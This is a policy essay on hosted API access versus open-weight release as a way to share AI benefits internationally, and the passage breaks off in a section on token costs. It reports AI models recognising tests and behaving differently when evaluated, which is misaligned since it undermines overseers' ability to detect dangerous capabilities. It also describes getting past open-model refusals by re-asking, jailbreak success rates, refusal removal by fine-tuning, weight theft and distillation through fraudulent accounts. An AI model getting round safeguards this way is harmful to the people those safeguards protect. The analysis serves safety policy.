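# Hosted API access as a way to share AI benefits without spreading model weights

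## What hosted access is and the argument for it

Under hosted access, the company that trained an AI model keeps it on its own computers and lets other people use it over the internet. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work this way. The main alternative is to publish the model, as Meta has done with Llama and the Chinese company DeepSeek with R1, so that anyone with enough hardware can run a private copy. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Most countries and nearly all firms will therefore get their most capable AI in one of these two ways or go without. Supporters of hosted access think it can give the rest of the world most of AI's benefits while keeping the dangerous abilities of the strongest models under someone's control.

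### One request, from a clinic's phone and back

Suppose a nurse in a rural clinic asks a phone app how to adjust the dose of a malaria drug for a child who weighs 11 kilograms. A small local company wrote the app, and there is no AI model on the phone.

The app adds some text, perhaps an instruction to follow the national treatment guidelines, and sends the whole message to a model provider through an application programming interface, or API. An API is a set of rules for how one program requests something from another. The message includes a key, a long string of characters that identifies the app company's account. The provider's servers, quite possibly on another continent, check the key and may filter the text for forbidden requests.

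Next the servers split the text into tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words. Each token becomes a list of numbers, and the chips in the data center combine those numbers with the model's weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers that the model learned in training, and a large model has billions of them. The calculation produces a score for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Running a trained model in this way is called inference. The answer sometimes passes through a second filter, and it appears on the nurse's screen a few seconds later. The provider counts the tokens in the request and the answer and bills the app company for them.

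The main reason to send a question about one child so far away is the cost of hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) examines what it took to run the strongest models of early 2025. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model needed at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before servers, electricity and staff. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, over its API, cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. If the nurse's exchange takes 500 tokens in and 300 out, it costs about 0.6 cents, and the clinic could ask about 33 million such questions for the price of the chips. Both figures date quickly, but the gap is wide enough that hosted access could remain cheaper for the clinic even if prices change a lot.

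The saving comes from sharing the machines, though, not from keeping the weights secret. Companies also sell open-weight models by the token, and the API price that Solaiman and colleagues listed for DeepSeek's v3, whose weights anyone can download, was less than a tenth of Claude's. Cheap inference is therefore an argument for hosting models but not, by itself, for withholding their weights.

The clinic never receives the model's weights. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without the provider and retrain it to behave differently.

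### What the provider keeps at each step

There are several levels of access between keeping a model entirely secret and letting anyone download it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the generative systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar scale, with the examples below.

| Form of release | What an outsider can do | What the provider still controls | Example |
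|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Everything | Flamingo (Google) |
| App or website | Type requests into the provider's own product | Accounts, features, filters, records of use, price, the version of the model, the off switch | Midjourney v7 |
| API | Send requests from other software and build products on the model | The same powers, minus the design of those products and direct contact with their users | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
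| Fine-tuning through an API | Also train an adjusted copy that stays on the provider's servers | The same as for an API, plus a veto over the training examples | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable weights | Run, study, alter and pass on the model | License terms, and whether to publish the next model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |

Some writers use "hosted access" to mean only the app. The wider sense covers every form of access in which outsiders can use the model while the provider keeps the weights. It suits the policy question better because the provider's powers change most at the last row of the table.

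The provider does lose some visibility and control in the earlier steps. It deals directly with the people who use its own app, but when another company serves customers through the API, the provider may see the text of the nurse's question without knowing that a nurse sent it. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples, also gives the customer some influence over the model's behavior. The app company might upload 2,000 anonymized case notes, and the provider would train an adjusted copy of the model on them. But the provider can read the notes first and delete the copy later.

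None of that is possible once someone has downloaded the weights. Websites can take a model down, which stops casual users, but copies on private disks remain. A company that hosts its model can fix a flaw for every user at once, while the publisher of an open-weight model can only release a new version and hope that people install it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that precautions before an open release matter all the more because the developer cannot take the release back.

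Developers have tried a middle course, giving the weights only to people they trust, with poor results. Stability AI began by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days. Meta restricted its first LLaMA model to approved researchers and others it judged case by case, and Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) report in *Democratising AI* that the weights were circulating publicly a week later. Solaiman points out that downloading a large model is no use to people who lack the machines to run it. This limitation affects a clinic far more than a government's hackers.

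### Where the idea came from

OpenAI released its 2019 language model GPT-2 in stages, with four sizes over nine months, and published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse. In June 2020, it offered the much more capable GPT-3 through an API instead. OpenAI's announcement (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the model. First, selling access would pay for research. Second, the models were so large and expensive to run that few besides bigger companies would have benefited from publication, whereas an API could make them available to smaller businesses. Third, the company could respond to misuse of a hosted model by adjusting access after release.

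The second reason is the benefit-sharing argument on a smaller scale, with small firms in place of poor countries. The first shows that the company had a financial interest in hosted access. The other two reasons could still be right, but someone without that interest should check them.

During early access, OpenAI approved customers individually and reviewed each application before it went live, asking how open-ended and risky it was and who its end users would be. OpenAI also cut off uses such as harassment, spam and deliberate deception.

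*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) turned this practice into a theory. It defines structured access as a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system that prevents the user from doing harm with the system and from escaping that restriction by altering or rebuilding it. The first aim requires use controls, which can be in the software or in the procedures around it. For example, a developer who doesn't want a model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who want diagnoses. Either choice would also cause problems for the nurse's app, even if the provider describes its controls as being for everyone's safety. The second aim requires modification and reproduction controls. The developer withholds the weights and the training code, guards its servers against theft, and caps the number of requests so that a customer cannot easily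 train an imitation on the model's answers (distillation).

A model is both information, in the form of a file that people can copy and inspect, and a tool that does work. A developer can reveal part of an ordinary secret and keep the rest, but Shevlane argued that no partial disclosure of a tool permits only the good uses. Microsoft researchers once tried a partial release with their chatbot DialoGPT, which they worried would produce offensive replies. They published the model without the last piece of code that turns its output into text, so users could either get nothing out of it or find a substitute for the missing code online and get everything. Hosted access avoids this problem by letting people use the model while the developer keeps the file. Laboratories that print DNA to order work in a similar way. They screen the orders and send customers the sequences, but keep the printer.

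Hosting also gives developers more time to respond to harm. The effects of a technology often become clear only when it is too late to reverse them, a difficulty scholars call the Collingridge dilemma. Shevlane's shorter essay, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, presents structured access as a partial solution, since a developer that discovers serious harm can narrow the service or withdraw it.

An obvious objection to hosted access is that it leaves the developer with a great deal of power. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access instead of the company that runs the servers. Shevlane also argued that giving out copies freely doesn't necessarily spread power, because people with authority and money often gain most from a tool. For example, if handcuffs became available to everyone, the police would still hold the power to arrest.

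The handcuffs example is a good answer to the claim that publishing weights makes people equal, but it doesn't show that a single company should hold the power. That part of the case depends on the first reply, which described an arrangement that did not exist. Shevlane acknowledged that OpenAI alone decided which applications of GPT-3 to permit.

### From safety to benefit sharing

Shevlane's subject was safe deployment. Whether the same arrangement is fair to countries that will never host a leading AI company is a separate question, and *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) is the most useful guide to it. The paper defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or broader social benefits, and it identifies three motives behind calls for it. The first is growth and development in poorer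 countries. The second is technological self-determination, a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and interests, without undue outside influence. The third is geopolitical, because states that lead in AI can use its benefits to win partners, enlarge their companies' markets or draw others into safety agreements.

They also distinguish three things one could share. Resources are the ingredients of AI development, such as chips, data and trained people. Access is the use of finished systems through apps, APIs or open weights. Money is a share of the profits or of the tax on them. Hosted access is one form of access, and it serves some of the three motives much better than others.

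Hosted access looks good for growth. A clinic that needs a correct dose from a model would not get a better answer by having the weights. Dennis and colleagues think it almost certain that most people will not need to develop their own systems to benefit from AI, and access spares recipients the full cost of research and training. In a summary of the same work, Clare, Manning and Dennis describe sharing access as relatively tractable, though it needs careful governance to prevent misuse. Providers also gain customers by offering access, unlike when they give away chips or profits.

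Hosted access does less for self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate AI. A country that rents a model over an API has not developed it, and can adopt it only for uses the provider permits. It can regulate the model on paper, but its leverage over a foreign company may amount to refusing the service. Seger and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "democratising" AI: wider use, wider participation in development, a wider spread of profits, and a public say in how AI is governed. Hosted access widens use. It helps a little with participation, since local firms can build products on the API and sometimes fine-tune the model, but by itself it does nothing to spread profits or give the public a say. A government worried mainly about dependence would do better to ask for shared resources, which Clare and colleagues link to self-determination, though they warn that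 this approach raises more concern about the spread of dangerous technology.

When the motive for sharing is geopolitical, the advantage of hosted access depends on whether a state is providing or receiving it. A leading state can offer access in return for adherence to safety standards, much as the American "Atoms for Peace" program of the 1950s offered civilian nuclear technology. The offer has force because the leading state can withdraw access, which the receiving state may reasonably see as a means of coercion.

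### The argument in four premises

Stated in full, the case for hosted access as a way to share AI's benefits runs like this:

1. Most of the value of AI to a country or a firm comes from using capable models, and little of it from owning or building them.
2. The main dangers of capable models are misuse and the spread of dangerous capabilities to more actors.
3. A provider that withholds the weights can control both.
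4. Providers and governments can make access cheap, wide and dependable.

If all four hold, hosted access gives the rest of the world most of what it would gain from the weights, at much less risk.

The first premise is plausible for the nurse and for anyone else who judges the benefits by whether services improve. It is less plausible for a finance ministry that also considers where the profits go, or for a country that wants an AI industry.

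The third has the firmest evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem because the risks cross borders, no one can reverse them after release, and safeguards are fairly easy to remove. For hosted models, OpenAI (2024) described in a comment to a US government agency how it and Microsoft detected state-linked hackers using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and disrupted their operations. If the hackers had held the weights, they could have run the models on their own machines without OpenAI knowing. The case shows that a host can find and stop abuse on its own service, but not what the hackers did next. Strong open-weight models also limit what any one company's monitoring can achieve.

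The fourth premise calls for wide, cheap and dependable access, and these differ greatly in difficulty. Wide access came largely through the market. Dennis and colleagues counted only seven UN member states, plus parts of Ukraine, missing from OpenAI's list of supported locations for ChatGPT in January 2025. Cheap access depends on falling costs, perhaps along with subsidies or regional prices. Dependable access is harder because it conflicts with the third premise. A provider that can cut off a hacker can also cut off a hospital, and if it gave up that power to reassure the hospital, it could no longer stop the hacker. Any workable version of the argument needs rules for who may cut off access, on what grounds and with how much notice.

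The second premise rests on an assumption about the models themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as lost jobs, and hosting mainly addresses malicious use. The argument is therefore strongest where models reliably do what their developers intend. The remaining danger is then misuse, which a provider can reduce by vetting customers, monitoring requests and closing accounts. These measures help less where models are less reliable. A hosted model can give the nurse a wrong dose just as a downloaded one can, and a fault in a model that serves a hundred countries reaches all of them on the same day. The host has the advantage of being able to repair the fault everywhere just as quickly, but only if it notices the problem. According to the same report, it has become more common for models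 to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected in testing.

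## What withholding the weights prevents

A company that hosts a model can screen its customers, refuse requests, monitor use, suspend accounts and correct the model after release. Supporters mean these five powers when they say that withholding the weights keeps dangerous abilities under control. Once someone downloads the model, the company loses some of these powers entirely, and the others remain only in a form that a determined user can remove.

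### The host's controls, before and after a download

A hosted API lets a developer screen customers before they send any request. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organizations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A developer that releases weights for download can't screen users this way. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a single release reaches every type of user at once, from people with tools they found online to groups with as much computing power as the developer. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety group, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. Z.ai has little reason to exaggerate the problem, which gives the observation some credibility.

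Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because these models are expensive and difficult to run. But a professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the altered version, so people who download it don't need the team's skills.

The host can put filters around the model to block forbidden requests or answers, and it can train the model itself to decline. The filters are separate software, so someone running a private copy can leave them out. The trained refusals are part of the weights and come with the download, but a little further training can remove them, even by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which ordinary, harmless training data eroded a model's safeguards.

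Tests of recent open models suggest that attackers often don't need to go to that trouble. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave hacking tasks to DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The model occasionally refused, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) tested GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published in August 2026. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic designed the tests and was evaluating a competitor's product, so the exact figures need some caution, but the overall result is consistent with AISI's.

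Removing dangerous material from the training data is the safeguard most likely to keep working after someone downloads the weights, because no one can reactivate an ability that the model never learned. Tse and colleagues call this one of the most durable defenses, though it fails when a user supplies the missing information along with the question. It also seems better suited to biology than to hacking, since repairing software requires knowing how it breaks.

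Monitoring can catch misuse that refusals miss, but only if a host keeps records across many requests. One request to explain an error message on a hospital's login page looks innocent, but four thousand from one account, about the login pages of 300 hospitals, look suspicious. If someone runs a private copy of the model, the developer gets no records of its use. Developers of open models can look for indirect signs, such as abuse of similar hosted models or altered versions on public websites. Tse and colleagues recommend both but admit that they don't make up for the missing records. Labels on AI-generated images and text also depend on hosting, because a host can add them to everything it serves, while a person with the weights can leave them off.

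Once a host has found an abuser, it can close the account. How well this works depends on the host's screening, since the abuser may open another account under a new name. Hosts can also cut off innocent customers, as happened in June 2026. The nearest equivalent for an open model is its license, but even a strict license would not stop the model from running. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT license, which allows almost any use. Firms that sell access to open models on their own servers can still suspend a customer, but the customer can then go to another seller or rent chips to run the model.

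The last control is the ability to correct a model after release. With an open model, the developer has to rely on people to install the new version. That may be enough for ordinary errors, since a clinic would presumably want the version that no longer gets malaria doses wrong, but someone using a model to break into hospitals has no reason to install a version that refuses to help.

A developer cannot recall released weights, because nobody keeps a list of the copies. A developer that is unsure how dangerous a model is can withhold the weights and still publish them later. This is a good argument for delay, but it weakens as soon as someone else obtains or publishes an equivalent model.

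### Theft

Even if a developer withholds a model's weights, an outsider could steal them, and their size alone doesn't protect them. At one byte each, GLM-5.3's 320 billion weights would fill about 320 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second could carry in 43 minutes. A company can slow the theft by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold the model, which still leaves room for answers to users because text needs very little capacity. With a limit of 10 megabits per second, the same theft would take three days, long enough for someone to notice.

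Slow connections don't help against a bribed employee or a compromised supplier. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American policy institute RAND, lists 38 ways to attack the security of model weights and proposes five levels of protection. The highest level is meant to withstand the most capable states, and no company could then achieve it alone.

A government that steals a model will probably keep it to itself, so its capabilities spread to one more actor instead of the thousands that publication would reach. Defenders can speed up their repairs when they see an open release, but they may not learn of a theft and would then go on believing they have time.

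### Distillation

A developer can distill a hosted model without breaking into the host's systems. The developer sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model on them. The new model gains some of the original's abilities at a fraction of what they cost to develop, although its weights are different and it usually falls short of the original.

In 2026, the companies that host leading models described this as an industrial activity. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic, OpenAI and US security agencies made more accusations later that year. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026) writes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that after American companies strengthened their defenses, Chinese developers went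 more than two months without a major release, which many people took as a confession. In October, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which became the strongest open-weight model once its weights were released.

She Zongming treats that model as a counterexample to the idea that Chinese progress is all distillation. Moonshot had already denied it, attributing the performance of its earlier K3 to original work on the model's architecture. The counterexample is weaker than it looks, because Moonshot could have collected answers before the defenses tightened or found a way around them, and original architecture is compatible with borrowed training data. But the accusers haven't shown how much of any model's ability came from distillation either, since the count of sixteen million exchanges measures the effort that went into copying and is little evidence of what the copiers gained.

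Distillation complicates sharing AI's benefits through hosted access because the outputs customers receive can be used to train another model to imitate the hosted one. Providers try to prevent this with identity checks, request caps and scrutiny of unusual traffic. These measures also affect legitimate customers, and a new company in a country where the provider has little business may look more suspicious than an established one in California.

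### How far behind the open models are

Even with perfect security, a provider controls an ability only until someone publishes a model that also has it. The current gap is short.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between closed and open models with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Raschka took the best open model's score and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as well. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, a gap of about three months. The leading closed model on December 3 was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368.

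The more important number for control in the same analysis is 64 days, the gap when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. That is how long closed companies had that level of ability to themselves. Because no better open model has appeared since, the gap has grown to 93 days, which is how out of date a user of open models is today. The gap at release was 71 days for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, 130 for DeepSeek R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true gap longer.

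In cybersecurity, open models are further behind. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into a single index, and most of them measure how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that, as of October 2026, the best closed model had first reached the score of the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months earlier.

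Using a different method, AISI estimated that an earlier model, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind closed models. On 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In simulated break-ins, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it had fewer simulated networks to test on. The gap had narrowed from AISI's 2025 estimate of six to ten months, but AISI warned that this didn't predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

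These numbers depend on the tests used as well as the models. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare for questions they have seen, deliberately or not. If so, gaps measured on public tests are too small, and a provider's control lasts somewhat longer than those gaps imply.

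### What a head start is worth

Suppose a company hosts a model with a dangerous ability and an equivalent open model arrives L months later. Withholding the weights gives the company L months of control over that ability. The company still controls newer abilities, but never for much longer than L months each. The value of this delay depends on what people do during it.

If a hosted model can find flaws in software, defenders may be able to use it to repair those flaws before an open model with the same ability arrives. Some systems, such as phones and browsers, can be repaired quickly because they update themselves. Others, such as hospital equipment, are slower because they may need a technician's visit or a new budget. The table shows what would still be exposed when the open model arrives if defenders repair 20% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month in the fast group and 5%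 in the slow group. Both rates are invented.

| Head start (L) | Fast group still exposed | Slow group still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 3 months | 51% | 86% |
| 6 months | 26% | 74% |
| 12 months | 7% | 54% |

In three months, defenders could search the most widely used software, fix the worst flaws and send out the fixes through automatic updates. They could also warn hospitals and power companies which systems to disconnect. In twelve months, those organizations could go through a budget cycle, replace equipment that no longer receives updates and train their staff. At these rates, over half of the slow group would still be exposed after twelve months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that the abilities of leading models became available on consumer hardware after about a year, so by then an attacker might not need a data center.

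In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through a program called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before models with similar abilities became available to attackers. Open weights with similar abilities became available when Z.ai released GLM-5.3, nearly five months after Mythos. Z.ai had held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tried the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

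Finding a flaw is only the start of repairing it, however. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied the delay between publishing a repair and getting it to users. The published repair reveals where the flaw was. In their experiments, GLM-5.3 used that information to build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. A defender who finds a flaw in the second month and publishes the repair just before the open model is released may therefore have helped the attacker. The head start protects users only if the repair is on their machines by then.

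The head start also goes only to those who have access. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.ai criticized Anthropic's approach on this point, arguing that advanced defensive tools should go to open-source developers and smaller security teams as well as to the partners of a few closed companies. A ministry of health that runs its own records software and isn't a partner benefits from the partners' L months of preparation only through the programs it shares with them.

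### How an agreement would change the head start

Under a nonproliferation agreement, developers would withhold, or at least delay, models above some level of danger in order to lengthen L. But L depends on whichever developer releases first. Suppose three developers could match a new hosted model and would otherwise publish after three, five and seven months. If the fastest agrees to wait a year, L rises only from three months to five. All three would have to agree for L to reach twelve months, and a fourth developer might catch up in the meantime.

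By Raschka's figures, the best open model is Chinese, so an agreement among American companies alone to withhold weights would leave the general gap at about three months. If only the Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, Amazon's Ergo would become the best open model and the gap would be about six months, or possibly more if American developers have been learning from Chinese models. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk, but it reportedly does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

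Tse and colleagues have drafted terms that open-weight developers might agree to, which sort models into three zones by risk. Developers would publish the weights of low-risk models, release riskier ones in stages or only to approved users, and suspend the release of any model that crosses a red line. The thresholds would be stricter for open models than for hosted ones, since a host's controls reduce some of the risk. The proposal is voluntary, and its example of good practice is Z.ai's own two-week delay, which added half a month to L. Still, it shows that a leading Chinese open-weight developer has accepted in principle that some weights should stay private.

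Publishing weights is a public act, so breaking an agreement not to publish them would be easy to detect, but it would be impossible to undo. Any penalty would therefore have to deter developers beforehand. The agreement would not prevent theft, and distillation could still help a developer outside it catch up.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a short-lived rule that placed the first US export controls on model weights, though its limits on chip exports got most of the attention. The weight controls covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, a level that few if any models had reached at the time. Sending those weights to most of the world would have required a license, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 close allies.

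The framework did not restrict hosted use. When a customer in Nairobi queries a model through an API, the weights stay where they are, so nothing the rule controlled crosses a border. Putting the weights on a server in Nairobi would have been an export, even if an American company owned the server. The export rule therefore let foreigners use the strongest models without having the weights.

The rule exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open ones. These exemptions were sensible, because licensing the export of a model is pointless when people can download its equal. They also meant that the controls would narrow as open models improved, and that the rule did nothing to lengthen L.

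In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the framework, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it and told officials not to enforce it. The administration said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The diplomatic complaint mostly concerned chips, but it shows how a foreign government sees a policy that lets its people use a product but not possess it.

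### Nonproliferation or resilience

Supporters of nonproliferation often compare advanced AI to nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states should guard chips and weights to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, much as they guard fissile material. The analogy supports caution about who gets access, but it gives less reason to expect the policy to last, because fissile material is hard to produce and weights are easy to copy.

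The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think it will fail because too many organizations can train capable models, the cost keeps falling, and stopping all of them would take extraordinary surveillance. They also think trying would do harm, because if a few companies supply everyone's AI, a single flaw or break-in can affect everyone, and those companies gain a great deal of power.

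They would put the effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to resist attacks and recover from them. One of their arguments bears directly on the host's controls. A model that receives a request for a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender wants to sell shoes or steal passwords. An email provider can check where the message came from and how many people received it, and a bank can question the transfer that follows. These defenses work regardless of which model wrote the email. (A host that monitors its accounts knows somewhat more than the model does, but it still doesn't see where the email goes.)

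The usual reply is that resilience takes time. Henry Papadatos of the safety organization SaferAI told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. Papadatos wants the industry not to publish dangerous abilities at all. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, answers that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach.

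The months after GLM-5.3's release gave both sides evidence. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, had claimed that an open version of Mythos in April would have been more or less fine, because GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold of ability and little seemed to have changed over a month later. A wave of critical security flaws that people called "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely kept the original view, though more nervously, and conceded that "fine" understated how expensive and turbulent this period would be for software companies.

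Lambert's comparison is incomplete because GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent almost five months repairing software with Mythos. The calm that followed is therefore weak evidence of what an open Mythos would have done in April, and it may even be evidence that withholding worked. Black October doesn't show that open models are to blame, either. Most of what Lambert describes is the disclosure of flaws, and disclosures would also surge if defenders were finding more flaws.

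Withholding weights and building resilience conflict less than their supporters suggest, because withholding gives defenders some time to build resilience. But with a gap of three to seven months, withholding can't be the whole plan. A company that keeps its weights secret without helping defenders mostly delays the problem.

This reasoning assumes that defenders can use the same ability as attackers, which is roughly true of software. A model that can find a flaw can help repair it, and the repair can reach millions of machines overnight. The assumption holds much less well in biology. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorization, a record, and their makers could not have started before they knew which virus to target. A few months' head start with a model that can help design a pathogen gives defenders no comparable list of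 things to fix. The case for withholding weights is therefore stronger in biology, and so is the case for an agreement that makes L as long as possible.

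## Price, connections and language

The case for withholding weights depends on people being able to use a model over the internet instead of downloading it. About 2 billion people are offline and can't do either. Everyone else needs a charged device, a provider that serves their country, a model that works in their language, and some way to pay if the free version isn't enough.

### Phones, power and data plans

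In high-income countries, 93% of people use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income ones, according to the United Nations agency for digital technologies (ITU, 2026). A lack of coverage explains little of the gap, since 97% of the world's people live within reach of at least a 3G network. A written question and its answer take up a few kilobytes, so 3G is enough for the nurse's app. Live video would need a faster connection, and 5G reaches only 4% of people in low-income countries.

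Phones and data plans are the harder part. In low-income countries, 57% of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone. In the least developed countries, a UN category that includes most low-income countries, the median mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average income per person, about three times the usual affordability target of 2%. But one phone can serve many people. The nurse's patients can benefit from the app without being online, so counts of internet users understate how many people hosted AI could help.

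Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) compares these conditions with actual use of AI:

| Share of people with | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Any use of generative AI, first quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% |

By a rough calculation, differences in internet access explain less than half of the gap in AI use between the North and the South. In the South, about 23 people use AI for every 100 who are online. If the South had the North's level of internet access and that ratio stayed the same, about 21% of its people would use AI, which would close nearly half the gap. The true effect is probably smaller, because the last people to get online tend to be poorer and less educated than those already online. The rest of the gap must come from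 other causes, such as skills, language, price or a lack of useful things to do with the technology.

By the second quarter of 2026, the shares had reached 28.8% in the North and 16.2% in the South, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), which reported on Microsoft's next release. Microsoft describes the gap as widening, and it did grow from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later. But use grew by about a quarter in both groups over that year, so the North's rate stayed at roughly 1.75 times the South's.

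Microsoft counts anyone aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period, so someone who tried a chatbot once counts as much as someone who uses one all day. Anthropic's data on Claude reflect how much people use it, and show larger differences between countries. In a 2025 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic found that Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected for its population, India 0.27 times and Nigeria 0.2 times. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) put the top 20 countries' share of per-capita use at 48%, up from 45% in the previous edition.

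Anthropic has also estimated that a 1% increase in a country's income per person goes with a 0.7% increase in Claude use per person. If that held everywhere, a country with a tenth of another's income per person would use Claude about a fifth as much per person. In *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, Strauss (2026) reanalyzed Anthropic's data and found that the relationship doesn't hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. This suggests that those countries don't have to become rich before using AI more.

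### Subscriptions and tokens

The best-known calculation of affordability comes from Dennis and colleagues. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year. In low-income countries, defined as those with an average annual income of $1,145 per person or less, that was at least 21% of average income, ten times the share that the affordability target allows for the whole data plan.

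Dennis and colleagues noted at the time that no leading developer charged less in poorer countries. OpenAI began to seven months later, when it introduced ChatGPT Go in India for 399 rupees a month, then about $4.50. Indians could pay through UPI, the country's instant payment system, which matters because many people in poorer countries have no card that works abroad. OpenAI later offered Indians a free year of Go and extended the plan to the rest of the world, at $8 a month in the United States. At the original Indian price, a year of Go would take just under 5% of an income of $1,145. That is much less than 21%, but still nearly as much as the data plan.

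Most users in poor countries presumably pay nothing. Free versions of the main chatbots are available almost everywhere, but they limit how much people can use them and often which model they can use. A free version is enough for a student with a few questions a day, but it is risky for a business or a clinic to rely on one because the provider can tighten the limits at any time.

The nurse doesn't need a subscription either, since the company behind the app pays by the token. Smaller models now cost much less than the 0.6 cents a question of early 2025. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini at $0.40 per million tokens read and $1.60 per million written in November 2026. At those prices, the same question would cost 0.07 cents, and a nurse who asked ten a day would use about $2.50 of tokens a year.

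For someone with an income of $1,145, the median data plan in the least developed countries would cost about $70 a year, or 28 times as much as those tokens. The connection is therefore a much bigger expense than the AI for light use through an app. For heavy use, the AI is the bigger expense. A software company running AI agents overnight can spend more on tokens in a day than the nurse's clinic does in a decade.

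### Why the same sentence costs more in Odia

The price per token is the same in every language, but the same text takes more tokens in some languages than in others. Before training a model, a developer builds a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The usual method starts with single bytes, finds the most common adjacent pair in a large sample of text, merges that pair into one token, and repeats until it has a vocabulary of perhaps 200,000 tokens. If most of the sample is English, common English words soon become single tokens. Words in Odia, the language of some 35 million people in eastern India, seldom occur often enough to be merged, so they stay split into smaller tokens.

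Researchers measure the effect with a ratio called the token premium:

premium = tokens needed in a given language ÷ tokens needed for the same content in English

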